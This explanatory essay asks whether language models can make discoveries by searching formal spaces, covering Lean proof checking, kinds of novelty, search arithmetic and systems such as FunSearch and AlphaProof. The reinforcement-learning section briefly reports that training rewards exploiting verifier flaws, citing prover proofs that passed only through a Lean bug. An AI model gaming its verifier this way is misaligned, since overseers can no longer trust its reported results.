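# Can large language models make new scientific discoveries by searching formalised knowledge?

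## What is formalised knowledge, and what makes a finding new?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text and can then write prose, computer code and mathematical proofs. Some researchers argue that LLMs can make new scientific discoveries by searching through the statements that a field's language allows. Whether they are right depends on which parts of science have a language exact enough for such a search, and on what counts as a new finding.

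On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found while working with Claude, Anthropic's LLM. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers, lie on a single line. Maier notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that there was no paper. The whole argument was published as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language and proof checker in which a computer confirms every step. A day later, Lean experts certified that the proof is correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

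The nineteenth-century doctor Ignaz Semmelweis claimed that doctors could prevent puerperal fever, which killed many women after childbirth, by washing their hands. Anybody could write this claim in a strict notation, but no computer could have checked it line by line, because it does not follow from the definitions of "fever" and "hand". Testing it meant getting doctors to wash their hands and then counting the deaths.

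### How a language model produces text

An LLM reads and writes tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of a word. A language model, as Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, explains, assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens before it. To write, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Since the draw is partly random, the same request can lead to a different text each time. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of a whole text:

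P(text) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) × …

If a model gives each correct token of a 100-token proof a probability of 0.9, it will write exactly that proof about once in 38,000 attempts. At 0.99 per token, it will do so in more than one in three attempts. Small improvements at each step therefore greatly expand what a model can find in a reasonable number of attempts.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large but fixed number of values that training adjusts. In the main phase of training, each adjustment makes the token that came next in some existing text slightly more probable. A model's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to candidate answers before anyone has tested them.

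Developers then usually train the model further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training makes the kinds of output that scored well more likely. This requires a verifier, meaning whatever decides whether a candidate is right, and works best when the verifier is fast and uses little compute, as a proof checker does. The training also rewards outputs that exploit flaws in the verifier. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, traced at least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an LLM for writing Lean proofs, to a bug that let a command report success on a proof that had never passed the ordinary check. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

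### What a proof checker guarantees

A formal language, such as a programming language or a system of logic, has exact rules for what counts as a well-formed statement and a valid step. Formalised knowledge is knowledge written in such a language, or in prose regular enough to translate into one. Mathematics fits this description better than any other field. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Thomas Hales, 2026) lists the four-colour theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem among the results that now have formal proofs, which computers have checked down to the basic rules of logic. Writing such proofs used to take specialists years. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Mitchell Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can formalise their own papers.

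Aryal gives a small example of how Lean works. The theorem is that if a, b and c are whole numbers with a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c + 1. The proof first uses a theorem from Lean's library to derive a ≤ c from the two assumptions. It then uses another, that any number at most c is also at most c + 1, to reach the conclusion. Lean translates this text into a single program, the proof term, and a small component called the kernel checks the term. If any step does not follow, the kernel rejects the proof.

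A proof can be a program because Lean treats every statement as a type of data and every proof of that statement as a piece of data of that type. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. To check the proof, Lean's kernel only has to confirm that the function returns the right type of data, which is routine for a computer.

Trust in a formal proof therefore depends on the kernel, and kernels can have bugs. Joachim Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a short spike of them in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding such errors. Lean's developers responded with more checkers, which other people wrote independently, and Breitner built one with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. The Riemann proof passed that checker and several others, so doubting it on logical grounds would now mean supposing that all of them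 share the same fault.

The kernel does not check, though, that the formal statement is the one its author intended. The audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues covered five widely used collections of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. Their software found 398 defects that it could certify mechanically, such as statements with a counterexample and statements with contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved. Some mistakes come from Lean's conventions. For example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and a formula that looks right can mean something else in Lean.

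Experts also make mistakes in formal statements. The Kepler conjecture is the claim that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the usual pyramid stacking. Hales led the project that proved it formally, and *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) describes a mistake in the formal statement that a reader noticed later. The theorem was meant to say that the density inside a ball of radius r is at most π/√18 + c/r, with the same constant c for all packings. The formal version allowed a different c for each packing. The two versions differ only in the order of two logical quantifiers, and the kernel accepts a proof of either.

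A simpler gap is that the code may prove a different theorem from the paper's. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, looks at 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. In around 38 cases the code leaves out the paper's main theorem. One paper gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves one of the paper's corollaries instead. OpenAI had not claimed that the main theorem was checked, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed it was.

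Kallel and El Louadi argue that better software won't close this gap. To check by machine that a formal statement matches an informal question, one needs a formal version of the question, which somebody then has to check, and so on until a person simply judges that the words and the symbols mean the same. Their argument seems to rule out a proof of the match, but an LLM might still make the judgement, fallibly, as a human reader does. Earlier judgements can also be reused. The Riemann hypothesis was in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, before Alpöge's proof, and specialists had already vetted the wording. His code only had to prove that exact statement, and two programs confirmed that it did. The ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026 needed more checking by people. The statements that people had to read made up only 0.263% of the code, but they contained 218 definitions of their own,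 each of which a specialist had to compare with the standard meaning.

### Three meanings of "new"

The cognitive scientist Boden distinguished two senses of "new". In *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009), she calls an idea psychologically new if it is new to the person who has it, and historically new if nobody has had it before. Her *Creativity in a Nutshell* gives the example of a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl has been creative, even though Shakespeare made the comparison first.

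In practice, a scientific finding is historically novel if it is new to the written record, since the record is all that anyone can search. A correct result presented as new but already in print is a rediscovery. For a person, the two kinds of novelty are usually easy to distinguish by whether she had read the earlier paper. An LLM has trained on a large part of the record, and outsiders rarely know exactly which part. When it produces a known result, it may have worked the result out or reproduced it.

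The probability a language model assigns to a text is an unreliable measure of the text's novelty. Aryal trained a simple language model on the code of Mathlib and then ran it on OpenAI's Lean proofs. These were less predictable than Mathlib's own, at 7.00 bits per token against 5.15, where each extra bit halves the probability. But 76% of the difference came from the names of lemmas, hypotheses and definitions, and two proofs with identical steps can differ greatly in their names and therefore in their probability. Moody (2025), in *Beyond Stochastic Parrots*, observes that almost any random string of letters is a historical novelty, and so is a book with one word changed.

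The last meaning of "new" is new in kind, and Boden distinguishes three ways of arriving at such an idea. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas that nobody had joined before, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Applied to existing results, this is recombination. Exploratory creativity works within an accepted set of rules and finds something they always permitted, as when a chemist identifies an unrecorded molecule of a known type. Transformational creativity changes the rules. Chemists once thought organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, which ruled out a ring structure for benzene. Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring, which made aromatic chemistry conceivable.

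Boden admits that the boundaries in her scheme are not sharp. Any change of rule, however small, allows something that was impossible before, so somebody must judge whether a change is superficial or fundamental. Some theorists treat changing the rules as exploration in a space of possible rules. Boden replies that transformation changes the starting rules, while exploration works within them. This settles the definition but leaves open whether a program that searches over rules could do what Kekulé did.

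She also thought, in 2009, that combination would be the hardest of the three for a computer. A program could easily pair ideas at random, but picking the pairs worth having required general knowledge that no program possessed. LLMs, which train on much of what people have written, now have much of that knowledge.

A finding can be new even if the method that produced it was dull. In *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity*, Duede gives the example of adding the numbers from 1 to 100. Gauss paired 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which made fifty pairs that each add up to 101, or 5,050 in total. A computer that adds the numbers one by one gets the same answer. Philosophers generally refuse to call the computer's method creative, because it is brute force. But if the sum had been an open problem, the computer would have solved it.

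### Correct, new and important

Correctness, novelty and importance are separate tests, and a result can pass one while failing another. The answer to a textbook exercise is correct but not new. Moody discusses Gottlob Frege's attempt to derive mathematics from logic, which was inconsistent and so failed at its main purpose, but still inspired Bertrand Russell. A result can also be correct and new but unimportant.

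RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years*, a June 2025 commentary, is mainly concerned with that last case. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had just said that scientists were getting "legitimately good and useful novel ideas" from the company's o3 and o4-mini models. The commentary replies that "useful" and "novel" are vaguer words than they look. Anyone can combine known facts into a correct statement that nobody has written down. Finding an interesting one is harder, and what researchers find interesting depends partly on their sense of beauty and on which topics are in fashion. The commentary expects some experts to call the models' ideas groundbreaking and others to dismiss them as obvious, with outsiders unable to tell who is right.

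He also doubted that an indisputable AI breakthrough would come soon, but one came in mathematics in less than a year and a half. He had named pure mathematics as the most likely field for one, because a computer can check a theorem completely, while a prediction about nature has to be tested in the laboratory. The Riemann hypothesis also avoided his other difficulty, because mathematicians had agreed on its importance for more than a century before anyone proved it, and everybody knew that there was no earlier proof in the literature. Few results have that advantage. When a model proves a theorem that nobody had asked about, Lean can check the proof, but somebody still has to search the literature for an earlier one and decide whether the theorem was worth proving.

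## How does the argument from search work?

The argument that LLMs can make discoveries by searching has four premises, and different researchers have published different parts of it:

1. People can write scientific, logical and mathematical knowledge in languages with regular rules.
2. The statements that such a language allows form a space, and a program can work through it.
3. The weights of an LLM give every candidate in that space a probability, and the useful candidates get enough of it to turn up in a realistic number of attempts.
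4. Machines write and check candidates faster than people do.

If all four are true, machines should reach findings that people have not.

Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing the Scientific Method with Large Language Models*, make nearly the whole argument from search. They describe research as a "search for rewards in an abstract knowledge space". In this picture, which they trace to Karl Popper, a scientist proposes a hypothesis, tests it and uses the result to choose the next one. An LLM could help by proposing hypotheses that people would miss and by making the tests cheaper. They admit that some human judges have rated LLM ideas as less novel, but think the speed at which LLMs produce ideas can still make them valuable.

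The rest of their review is more cautious. LLMs sometimes hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact, and Zhang and colleagues wonder whether these errors could supply conjectures for an LLM to filter and rank for testing. As far as they could tell, nobody had explored this. They also think that asking a good question matters as much as answering one, and that getting a machine to ask good questions remains an unsolved problem. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, didn't have this problem, because each move it played produced a new position and so a new question. A scientist who has confirmed a hypothesis still has to decide what to ask next. The four premises assume that somebody has already chosen a target, such as a statement to prove.

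Swan, Kido and colleagues (2023) made a broader version of the argument earlier, in *Math Agents*. They define a "formalization space" that contains all systematic methods, whether mathematical, algorithmic or programmatic. They suggest that LLMs have made it normal to think about an entire space of possibilities, such as all possible programs or all possible mathematics, where people used to think about the part they knew. In their view, every sentence anybody could say already exists as a path through a graph of the language, and a speaker only follows that path.

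This is true in a sense, but it supports the argument very little. A list of every possible one-page text contains a proof of every theorem that has a one-page proof, but it also contains the same proof with a minus sign missing, and nothing in the list shows which version is correct. Swan and colleagues also use "formal" loosely. In their account, natural language becomes formal when people digitise it, but digitising a language does not give it rules for valid steps.

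Yang-Hui He (2024), in *A Triumvirate of AI Driven Theoretical Discovery*, makes this argument only for mathematics. One can treat a proposition as a string of symbols and its proof as the strings that lead up to it, which makes mathematics a language like any other. He thought that an approach based on LLMs "should produce new mathematics" if it had a database of all contemporary mathematics in a language like Lean, but that such a database was many decades away. Two years later LLMs were writing formal mathematics themselves, so the approach no longer had to wait for people to finish the database.

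### What "parametric" can mean

People who call the space of knowledge "parametric" may mean any of three things, and the argument works for only one of them.

Proponents may mean a search over the expressions that a grammar generates. In a small language for arithmetic, an expression is either a number or two expressions joined by a plus or times sign. Whoever builds an expression chooses one of these rules at each point, and the choices act as parameters. The rules generate endless separate expressions, all well formed but many false or pointless.

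They may mean the weights of a model, where each point in the space is one complete setting of the weights. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) use the word in this way in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*. Their imagined mathematical agent has a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation, and it adjusts the numbers in that rule according to the rewards it has earned. Each point in this space therefore represents a policy for writing theorems rather than a theorem.

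Or they may mean positions in an embedding, which turns each word or equation into a list of numbers so that similar items lie close together. Swan and colleagues did this with 947 equations from ten papers and plotted the results to see which equations formed clusters. The essay *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* describes a more ambitious case from 2019. Tshitoyan and colleagues gave each of about 500,000 words in 3.3 million materials science abstracts a position made of 200 numbers. They then ranked materials by how close their formulas lay to the word "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. When they repeated this using only abstracts published before a given year, the top 50 materials were eight times as likely as a random material to be studied as thermoelectrics in the next five years. The method pointed to neglected candidates,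 but it could rank only formulas already in the abstracts, so it could not propose new ones.

The argument from search depends on the weights, because they determine where a program searches first within the space defined by a grammar. Even if related equations are close together in an embedding, that does not show that an LLM can produce the next equation.

### Earlier searches

In 1956 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon built the Logic Theorist, which Yang-Hui He calls arguably the first AI system. It proved some of the propositions in *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to build mathematics up from logic. The program worked backwards from the statement it had to prove and used rules of thumb to choose which steps to try, because trying every possible step took too long even in elementary logic.

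Thirty years later Don Swanson, an information scientist, tried something similar on ordinary prose. If one group of papers links A to B, another links B to C, and nobody has read both, the link between A and C is what he called "undiscovered public knowledge". Papers on fish oil reported that it improved blood circulation, and papers on Raynaud's syndrome described it as a disorder of the circulation. In 1986 Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment by recombining these findings, with no step that required a new idea. A clinical trial supported the proposal in 1989.

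Swanson had a very good prior, which came from his own illnesses. According to *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?*, he suffered from Raynaud's syndrome himself. He also had frequent migraines, and another of his successes was the proposal that magnesium could relieve them. Later researchers who tried to recover the link between fish oil and Raynaud's from word statistics alone found that they needed prior knowledge to pick it out from all the other links.

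Without such a prior, a program would have to judge every pair of papers. Elicit's *Looking for Hidden Gems in Scientific Literature* (2025) estimates that around 100 million papers have been published, which makes about 5 × 10¹⁵ pairs. At a million pairs a second, judging them all would take about 160 years. Most pairs would be worthless, and the promising ones would still need slow and costly tests. Elicit, which makes AI tools for researchers, concludes that the method has led to few real discoveries. It also notes that for three decades the field mostly tested new methods by checking whether they could rediscover Swanson's handful of links.

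How long must a search take if it has no prior at all? Leonid Levin answered this in 1973 for problems whose answers a computer can check. His method runs every possible program side by side and gives each a share of the computing time that halves with every extra bit of the program's length. Suppose that some program of *l* bits finds and checks the answer in *t* steps. Levin's method then finds the answer in at most about

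2ˡ × *t* steps,

even though nobody knew beforehand which program would work. The factor 2ˡ stays the same however large the problem gets, so in theory the method is as fast as the best program, up to a constant. In practice the constant is ruinous. For a program of only 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, it is roughly 10³⁰.

An LLM can improve on this by changing the shares. If the model gives the right candidate a probability *P*, and a program draws candidates from the model and spends *t* steps on each, the search takes about *t*/*P* steps on average, so it gets shorter as *P* rises.

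### The arithmetic of a proof

If a proof has 20 steps and 1,000 different steps are possible at each point, there are 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ paths of that length. A computer that tested a billion billion paths a second would need more than 10²⁴ times the age of the universe to try them all.

If an LLM picks the right step with probability 0.3, its chance of getting all 20 steps of the proof right is 0.3²⁰, or about 1 in 29 billion. That would still take many attempts, but the model has shortened the search by a factor of more than 10⁴⁹.

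Dividing the proof into lemmas reduces the search further. If someone splits it into four lemmas of five steps, and a checker can confirm each lemma separately, then each lemma takes 1/0.3⁵, or about 412, attempts on average. All four take about 1,650, and each attempt is a quarter as long. The reduction is so large because a proved lemma stays proved, so the numbers of attempts for the four lemmas add up instead of multiplying.

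Checking every step as it comes would be better still. If a checker could confirm that each step belonged to the proof, the model would need only about 67 tries in all. But Lean can confirm only that a step is legal, and most legal steps don't lead to a proof.

Barkeshli and colleagues give the general form of the argument. If there are *b* choices at each step and the proof is *D* steps long, a brute-force search takes about *b*ᴰ attempts. Searching forwards from the axioms and backwards from the goal until the two searches meet cuts this to about 2*b*^(D/2), and adding more intermediate points cuts it further. Good heuristics reduce *b* to an effective value not far above 1. But the time still grows exponentially with the length of the proof, so a search with a given amount of computation will almost never find proofs beyond a certain length.

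This limit depends much more on the quality of the prior than on computing power, so the premise about the prior matters much more to the argument than the premise about speed. For a model with a 0.3 chance per step, a thousand times more computing adds fewer than six steps. If the chance per step rises to 0.6 and the budget stays at 29 billion attempts, the limit rises from 20 steps to 47. These estimates cover only one style of search, and a far better style may exist. If P equalled NP, a computer could find any reasonably short proof about as easily as it checks one. Most experts doubt that P equals NP, but nobody has proved it either way.

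The figure of 29 billion assumes that each step has a 0.3 chance of being right, whatever came before. In real proofs, some steps are much harder than others. Suppose that nineteen steps are routine, with a probability of 0.9 each, and that the model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the remaining step because nobody has written anything like it. The whole proof then takes about 7.4 million attempts on average. Splitting it into four lemmas reduces this only to about 1.5 million, because one lemma still contains the hard step. Repeated attempts also help little if the model misreads the problem in the same way each time. However, many theorems have several proofs, and each extra route raises the chance of success.

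The figure of 1,650 also assumes that somebody has found the right lemmas. Suppose only one proposed set in 1,000 is good, and the program spends 1,650 attempts on each set before giving up. The total is 1.65 million attempts, still about 17,000 times fewer than 29 billion. Splitting stops saving attempts only when good sets are rarer than about one in 17 million. So the search can work even if the model rarely proposes a good set, provided that it would propose the needed lemmas at all. A proposed lemma may also be false, or true but harder to prove than the theorem, and repeated failures to prove it do not show which.

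### What a search cannot settle

In one sense, a program can search all of mathematics by writing out every text in order of length and having Lean's kernel check each one. If a statement has a proof, the program eventually finds it; otherwise it runs for ever without reporting that it has failed. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that in any consistent system of axioms that can express ordinary arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer can list, some statements have neither a proof nor a disproof. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each showed that no general method can tell in advance which statements have proofs.

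It follows that no program can calculate a safe time to stop. Suppose a program could calculate, for every statement, a maximum length for its shortest proof, if it has one. Another program could then try every proof up to that length and, if none worked, conclude that the statement has no proof. Church and Turing ruled out any such method. So whatever computable formula sets the limit, some short, provable statements have no proof within it.

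This weakens the premise that a program can work through the space, because the program can list the space but cannot know when to give up on a part of it. Defenders have a good reply, which Yang-Hui He credits to the mathematician Minhyong Kim: mathematicians rarely worry about whether the proposition they are working on is provable. Nobody is about to run out of statements that are both decidable and interesting. People also search under the same limits, so the theorems give them no advantage over machines.

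When a statement turns out to be undecidable, mathematicians can change the axioms. Barkeshli and colleagues mention Goodstein's theorem, which says that certain sequences of whole numbers always reach zero, though they can grow enormously first. The usual axioms of arithmetic cannot prove it, but those of set theory can. A search using only the axioms of arithmetic would never have found a proof, so somebody had to decide to look in a larger system.

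Stephen Wolfram, who created the Wolfram Language for technical computing, raises a different difficulty in the Wolfram Institute's *Can AI Solve Science?* He argues that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find out what they do faster than by running every step. His standard example is the cellular automaton, a row of cells in which each cell's next colour depends on the colours of its neighbours. Some simple rules produce patterns that look random. Wolfram trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of one such automaton and asked it to continue the pattern. It got the simple regions right and the complicated ones only vaguely right, and further training seemed unlikely to help much.

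In Wolfram's view, the same thing can happen to proofs, so that there is no shorter way to find one than following every branch. That would weaken the premise about the prior, because the weights would have no regularity to capture. Faster search would help only in proportion to the extra computing.

The experiment is less damaging than it looks, because the network was small and had to guess the pattern without running the rule. An LLM today can write a program that runs the rule and gives the exact answer. Irreducibility would then slow it down, as it does everyone else. Wolfram also accepts that every irreducible system contains pockets of reducibility, where shortcuts exist, and he thinks science has always worked within them. A defender of search can say that LLMs need only these pockets. Wolfram expected irreducibility to make it hard for AI to help much at the frontier of mathematics.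 The proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts against that expectation, although it may only show that famous problems tend to lie inside the pockets.

Wolfram's other objection to the prior is harder to answer. He argues that a network trained on the existing literature will look for "more of the same". His own best finds came from blind enumeration. In 2000 he listed possible axioms for logic and found that all of logic follows from a single axiom with six operations. The simplest system known before then had nine. A similar search found a Turing machine, an idealised computer, with only two states and three colours, which others later proved capable of any computation. Wolfram says he would never have constructed either himself.

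Still, these searches worked because the spaces were small enough to exhaust. Nobody can enumerate a space of 10⁶⁰ paths, so any search of it has to be biased. The bias may also matter less than Wolfram fears. A proof can be new even if each of its steps is ordinary, and a model that gives every ordinary step a reasonable probability can reach it. But the model's prior makes it hard to reach a proof that needs a strange step, like the one-in-a-million step in the arithmetic above.

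The premise about language also has a gap, because the formal language that the argument relies on may not exist when a discovery is made. Yang-Hui He points out that mathematicians write their papers backwards, since they experiment and guess before they set out definitions, theorems and proofs. Isaac Newton and Leonhard Euler manipulated the expressions of calculus long before anybody had a proper notion of convergence, and Évariste Galois worked with the structure of groups before there was a definition of a group. LLMs are better placed here than the Logic Theorist was, because they also train on informal writing and can guess in prose before they prove anything in Lean. But plenty of working knowledge is never published. Elicit lists the skills that scientists pass on only in person and the results that companies keep to themselves.

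### The part of mathematics that people see

Barkeshli and colleagues define the space of statements precisely, as a network with one node for every statement that follows from a given set of axioms. The network is a hypergraph, in which a single link can join more than two nodes, unlike in an ordinary graph. They use one because a proof step often combines several statements. For example, it takes both A and "if A then B" to reach B. The axioms lie at the bottom, and each round of deduction adds whatever follows in one step from the statements already there.

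The hypergraph grows extremely fast. If you start with ten statements and only join them in pairs with the word "and", you get about 100 results after the first round, 10,000 after the second and 10³² after the fifth, none of them worth knowing. Human mathematics is a tiny part of the hypergraph. Even an AI that takes in a million times more than a person gains little against such growth, and Barkeshli and colleagues expect that machines will always leave whole directions unexplored.

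This is evidence against the premise about speed, as the arithmetic was, and against any hope that machines will finish mathematics. It doesn't undermine the conclusion, which requires only that people have missed some findings. It does suggest that those findings will be where definitions and lemmas shorten the proofs, because long proofs can't be found otherwise. The longest proof in Mathlib takes about 600 lines, but if it were written out in Lean's basic terms, with every lemma repeated in full wherever the proof uses it, its length would be about 10¹⁰⁴, which no machine could find or even store. An AI has to keep to the compressible parts of the hypergraph, as people do, and the definitions it has learned from people lead it to the parts they already know. It could add its own definitions, but each one is another option to try at every later step, and researchers have not worked out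 how to reward a program for inventing a good one.

Nearly all the statements in the hypergraph are worthless, so a search for findings also needs some test of worth, which the four premises do not supply. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest a measure they call efficiency:

*E* = *m* / *l*,

where *l* is the length of the statement and *m* is the total length of all the statements in its simplest proof. A theorem scores highly if it is easy to state and hard to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem, which takes one line to state and took more than three centuries to prove, would do very well. Wolfram reports a related pattern in elementary logic. He listed its theorems from the simplest upwards and marked those that do not follow from earlier ones in the list. They were almost exactly the theorems to which textbooks give names.

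So a theorem's worth may be partly computable, at least in a small, well-explored field. But efficiency alone would also give high scores to many worthless theorems. For example, the statement that no assignment of true and false satisfies a long, patternless logical formula may have a proof vastly longer than the statement itself, and so score very well. Barkeshli and colleagues give such statements as examples of what people neither understand nor care about. They think such a proof differs from that of Fermat's Last Theorem in that no set of definitions will make it much shorter.

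## How do language models carry out the search?

The calculations so far assumed a program that draws candidates from an LLM and tests each one independently. Working systems also use the result of each test to decide what to try next. By 2026 researchers had built four main designs, which search for programs, formal proofs, proofs in ordinary prose and scientific software.

### Searching for programs

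In 2023 Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues applied to the cap set problem in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. Each point in the problem is a list of *n* digits, each 0, 1 or 2, where *n* is the number of dimensions. Mathematicians add points digit by digit, keeping the remainder after dividing by three. A cap set is a collection of points in which no three add up to zero, or equivalently, no three lie on a line. The largest possible size is known only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and the largest cap set found before FunSearch contained 496 of them. The search space has around 3¹⁶⁰⁰ members, too many to check.

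FunSearch looks for a short Python function that builds a good set, instead of looking for the set itself. The researchers wrote a fixed program, the skeleton, which ranks all the points, goes down the list and adds each point unless it would complete a line. The LLM writes only the function that does the ranking. Each round of the search has five steps:

1. The system keeps its earlier functions in separate groups, called islands. It picks one island and draws two functions from it, favouring high scores and short code.
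2. It puts the two functions into a prompt, the worse one first, and adds the opening line of a third.
3. The LLM writes the third function.
4. An evaluator runs the function inside the skeleton and counts the points in the resulting set. It throws away functions that crash or run for too long.
5. The system stores the function and its score on the same island.

The system periodically empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of a good function from a surviving island. This keeps the whole search from settling too early on one idea.

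The researchers chose Codey as FunSearch's LLM because it was fast, although slower models wrote better code. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions after on the order of a million samples. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports that only 4 of 140 runs reached 512.

In three dimensions, for example, there are 27 points (x, y, z), and the largest cap set has nine. If the ranking function treats all points alike and the skeleton takes them in numerical order, the skeleton keeps the eight points that contain no 2. If the LLM instead writes a function that ranks the points with z = x² + y² first, the skeleton keeps all nine of them, because no three lie on a line. The score rises from eight to nine, and the function is added to the database, from which it can be included in later prompts.

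Suppose the LLM had written the equally plausible z = x² − y² instead. Some of the favoured points now lie on lines together, so the skeleton has to skip three of them, and after adding two others it is back at eight. The evaluator can tell the two functions apart without any theory of quadratic equations. To confirm that no three of nine points lie on a line, it checks 84 triples, which takes a computer well under a millisecond and always gives the right answer. The search can succeed even if the LLM cannot predict which sign is correct, as long as it eventually writes both versions.

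This is why a fast, exact verifier matters more than a better LLM. A better LLM shortens the search, but if it is right 99 times in 100, someone still has to find the wrong answer. An exact verifier rejects every wrong answer, even when the LLM is poor.

The proposer still matters. The researchers replaced the LLM with random edits to the code on a related problem, which asks for a recipe for combining small cap sets into large ones. After more than 50 million programs, the random edits had not come within 240 of the target of 3,003 elements. With Codey, two of five runs reached it, at around two million programs each. StarCoder, an open LLM for code, missed the target in all five runs but still beat the previous record for the problem. So FunSearch needed an LLM, but a fairly ordinary one was enough. The skeleton also mattered a great deal, since no run without it reached the target.

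Searching for programs also changes which objects are found. Fewer than 1% of the complete recipes of one smaller size have a certain symmetry. Three of five runs found a complete recipe of that size, and all three recipes were symmetric. A symmetric object has a shorter description, so a search over short programs is more likely to find it. The researchers noticed the symmetry by reading the code, then found larger recipes by restricting the search to symmetric ones.

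AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's 2025 successor to FunSearch, rewrites whole files of up to hundreds of lines, while FunSearch evolved one function of 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve also uses stronger LLMs and needs thousands of samples rather than millions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. The system matched the best known result on most of them and improved on it in several.

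A call to an LLM takes far more time and compute than testing one arrangement of points. AlphaEvolve's main trick for dealing with this, called search mode, is to evolve programs that search. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and is scored on the best object it reaches. One LLM call can then set off millions of tests. The resulting programs are often hard to understand, but they find ordinary mathematical objects that people can study.

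In a second setting, the generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve searches for one program that works at every size. Georgiev and colleagues used it to look for small Kakeya sets, which are sets of points in a finite grid that contain a line in every direction. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction slightly smaller than the best known. Deep Think, a version of Google's Gemini LLM that reasons at length, then proved a formula for its size, and another system translated the proof into Lean. The proofs for four and five dimensions were too hard to translate, so people checked them by hand.

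AlphaEvolve's results depended partly on what the mathematicians told it. On a relative of the Kakeya problem, it found only weak constructions without hints. The researchers then told it the size of the best known construction, but not how to build it, and it matched that size. They also report that experts in a problem always got much better results from AlphaEvolve than non-experts did. The verifier was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the prompts.

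### Searching for formal proofs

When the search is for a proof, Lean can verify it. AlphaProof, also from DeepMind, follows the company's programs for Go and chess by treating theorem proving in Lean as a game (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). The position is the list of current assumptions and the goals still to prove. A move is a tactic, a short Lean command that changes that list, for example by introducing a new number or splitting a goal in two.

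A neural network with 3 billion parameters reads the position and outputs a set of promising tactics, which is the prior in its most literal form, and an estimate of how many more steps the proof needs. Lean runs each tactic and returns the new position, and a tree search goes deeper where the estimates are best. If a tactic splits a goal, the search has to prove every part, but it can work on each part separately, which reduces the search in the same way as the lemmas in the arithmetic above. The system stores the tree of positions during a proof, and it stores what it learns during training in the network's weights.

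Lean cannot determine which legal steps lead towards a proof, so the search uses the estimate of remaining steps to choose where to look. Errors in the estimate do not affect correctness, because only Lean determines whether a proof is valid.

AlphaProof's network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, and then on about 300,000 single steps from human proofs in Mathlib. Reinforcement learning needed far more problems than people had written in Lean, so an LLM translated about a million problems from ordinary language, producing around 80 million formal versions. Many translations were presumably wrong, but that mattered little for training because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement, which AlphaProof could learn from proving or disproving.

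After this training, AlphaProof solved about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, with only 300 simulated lines of play per problem. Earlier versions of the network could not reach that level even with far more search. Extra computing alone helped less. Searching 360 times longer, for 12 hours instead of 2 minutes on one of Google's TPU chips, added a little over 10 percentage points on two sets of hard problems. This agrees with the earlier arithmetic, in which the limit on a search depends more on the prior than on speed.

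For the hardest problems, AlphaProof updates its prior by writing many variants of the problem, such as special cases and generalisations, and training on them before returning to the original. This added another 15 points but used hundreds of TPU-days per problem. At the 2024 Olympiad, the system proved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the contest, but took days to do so.

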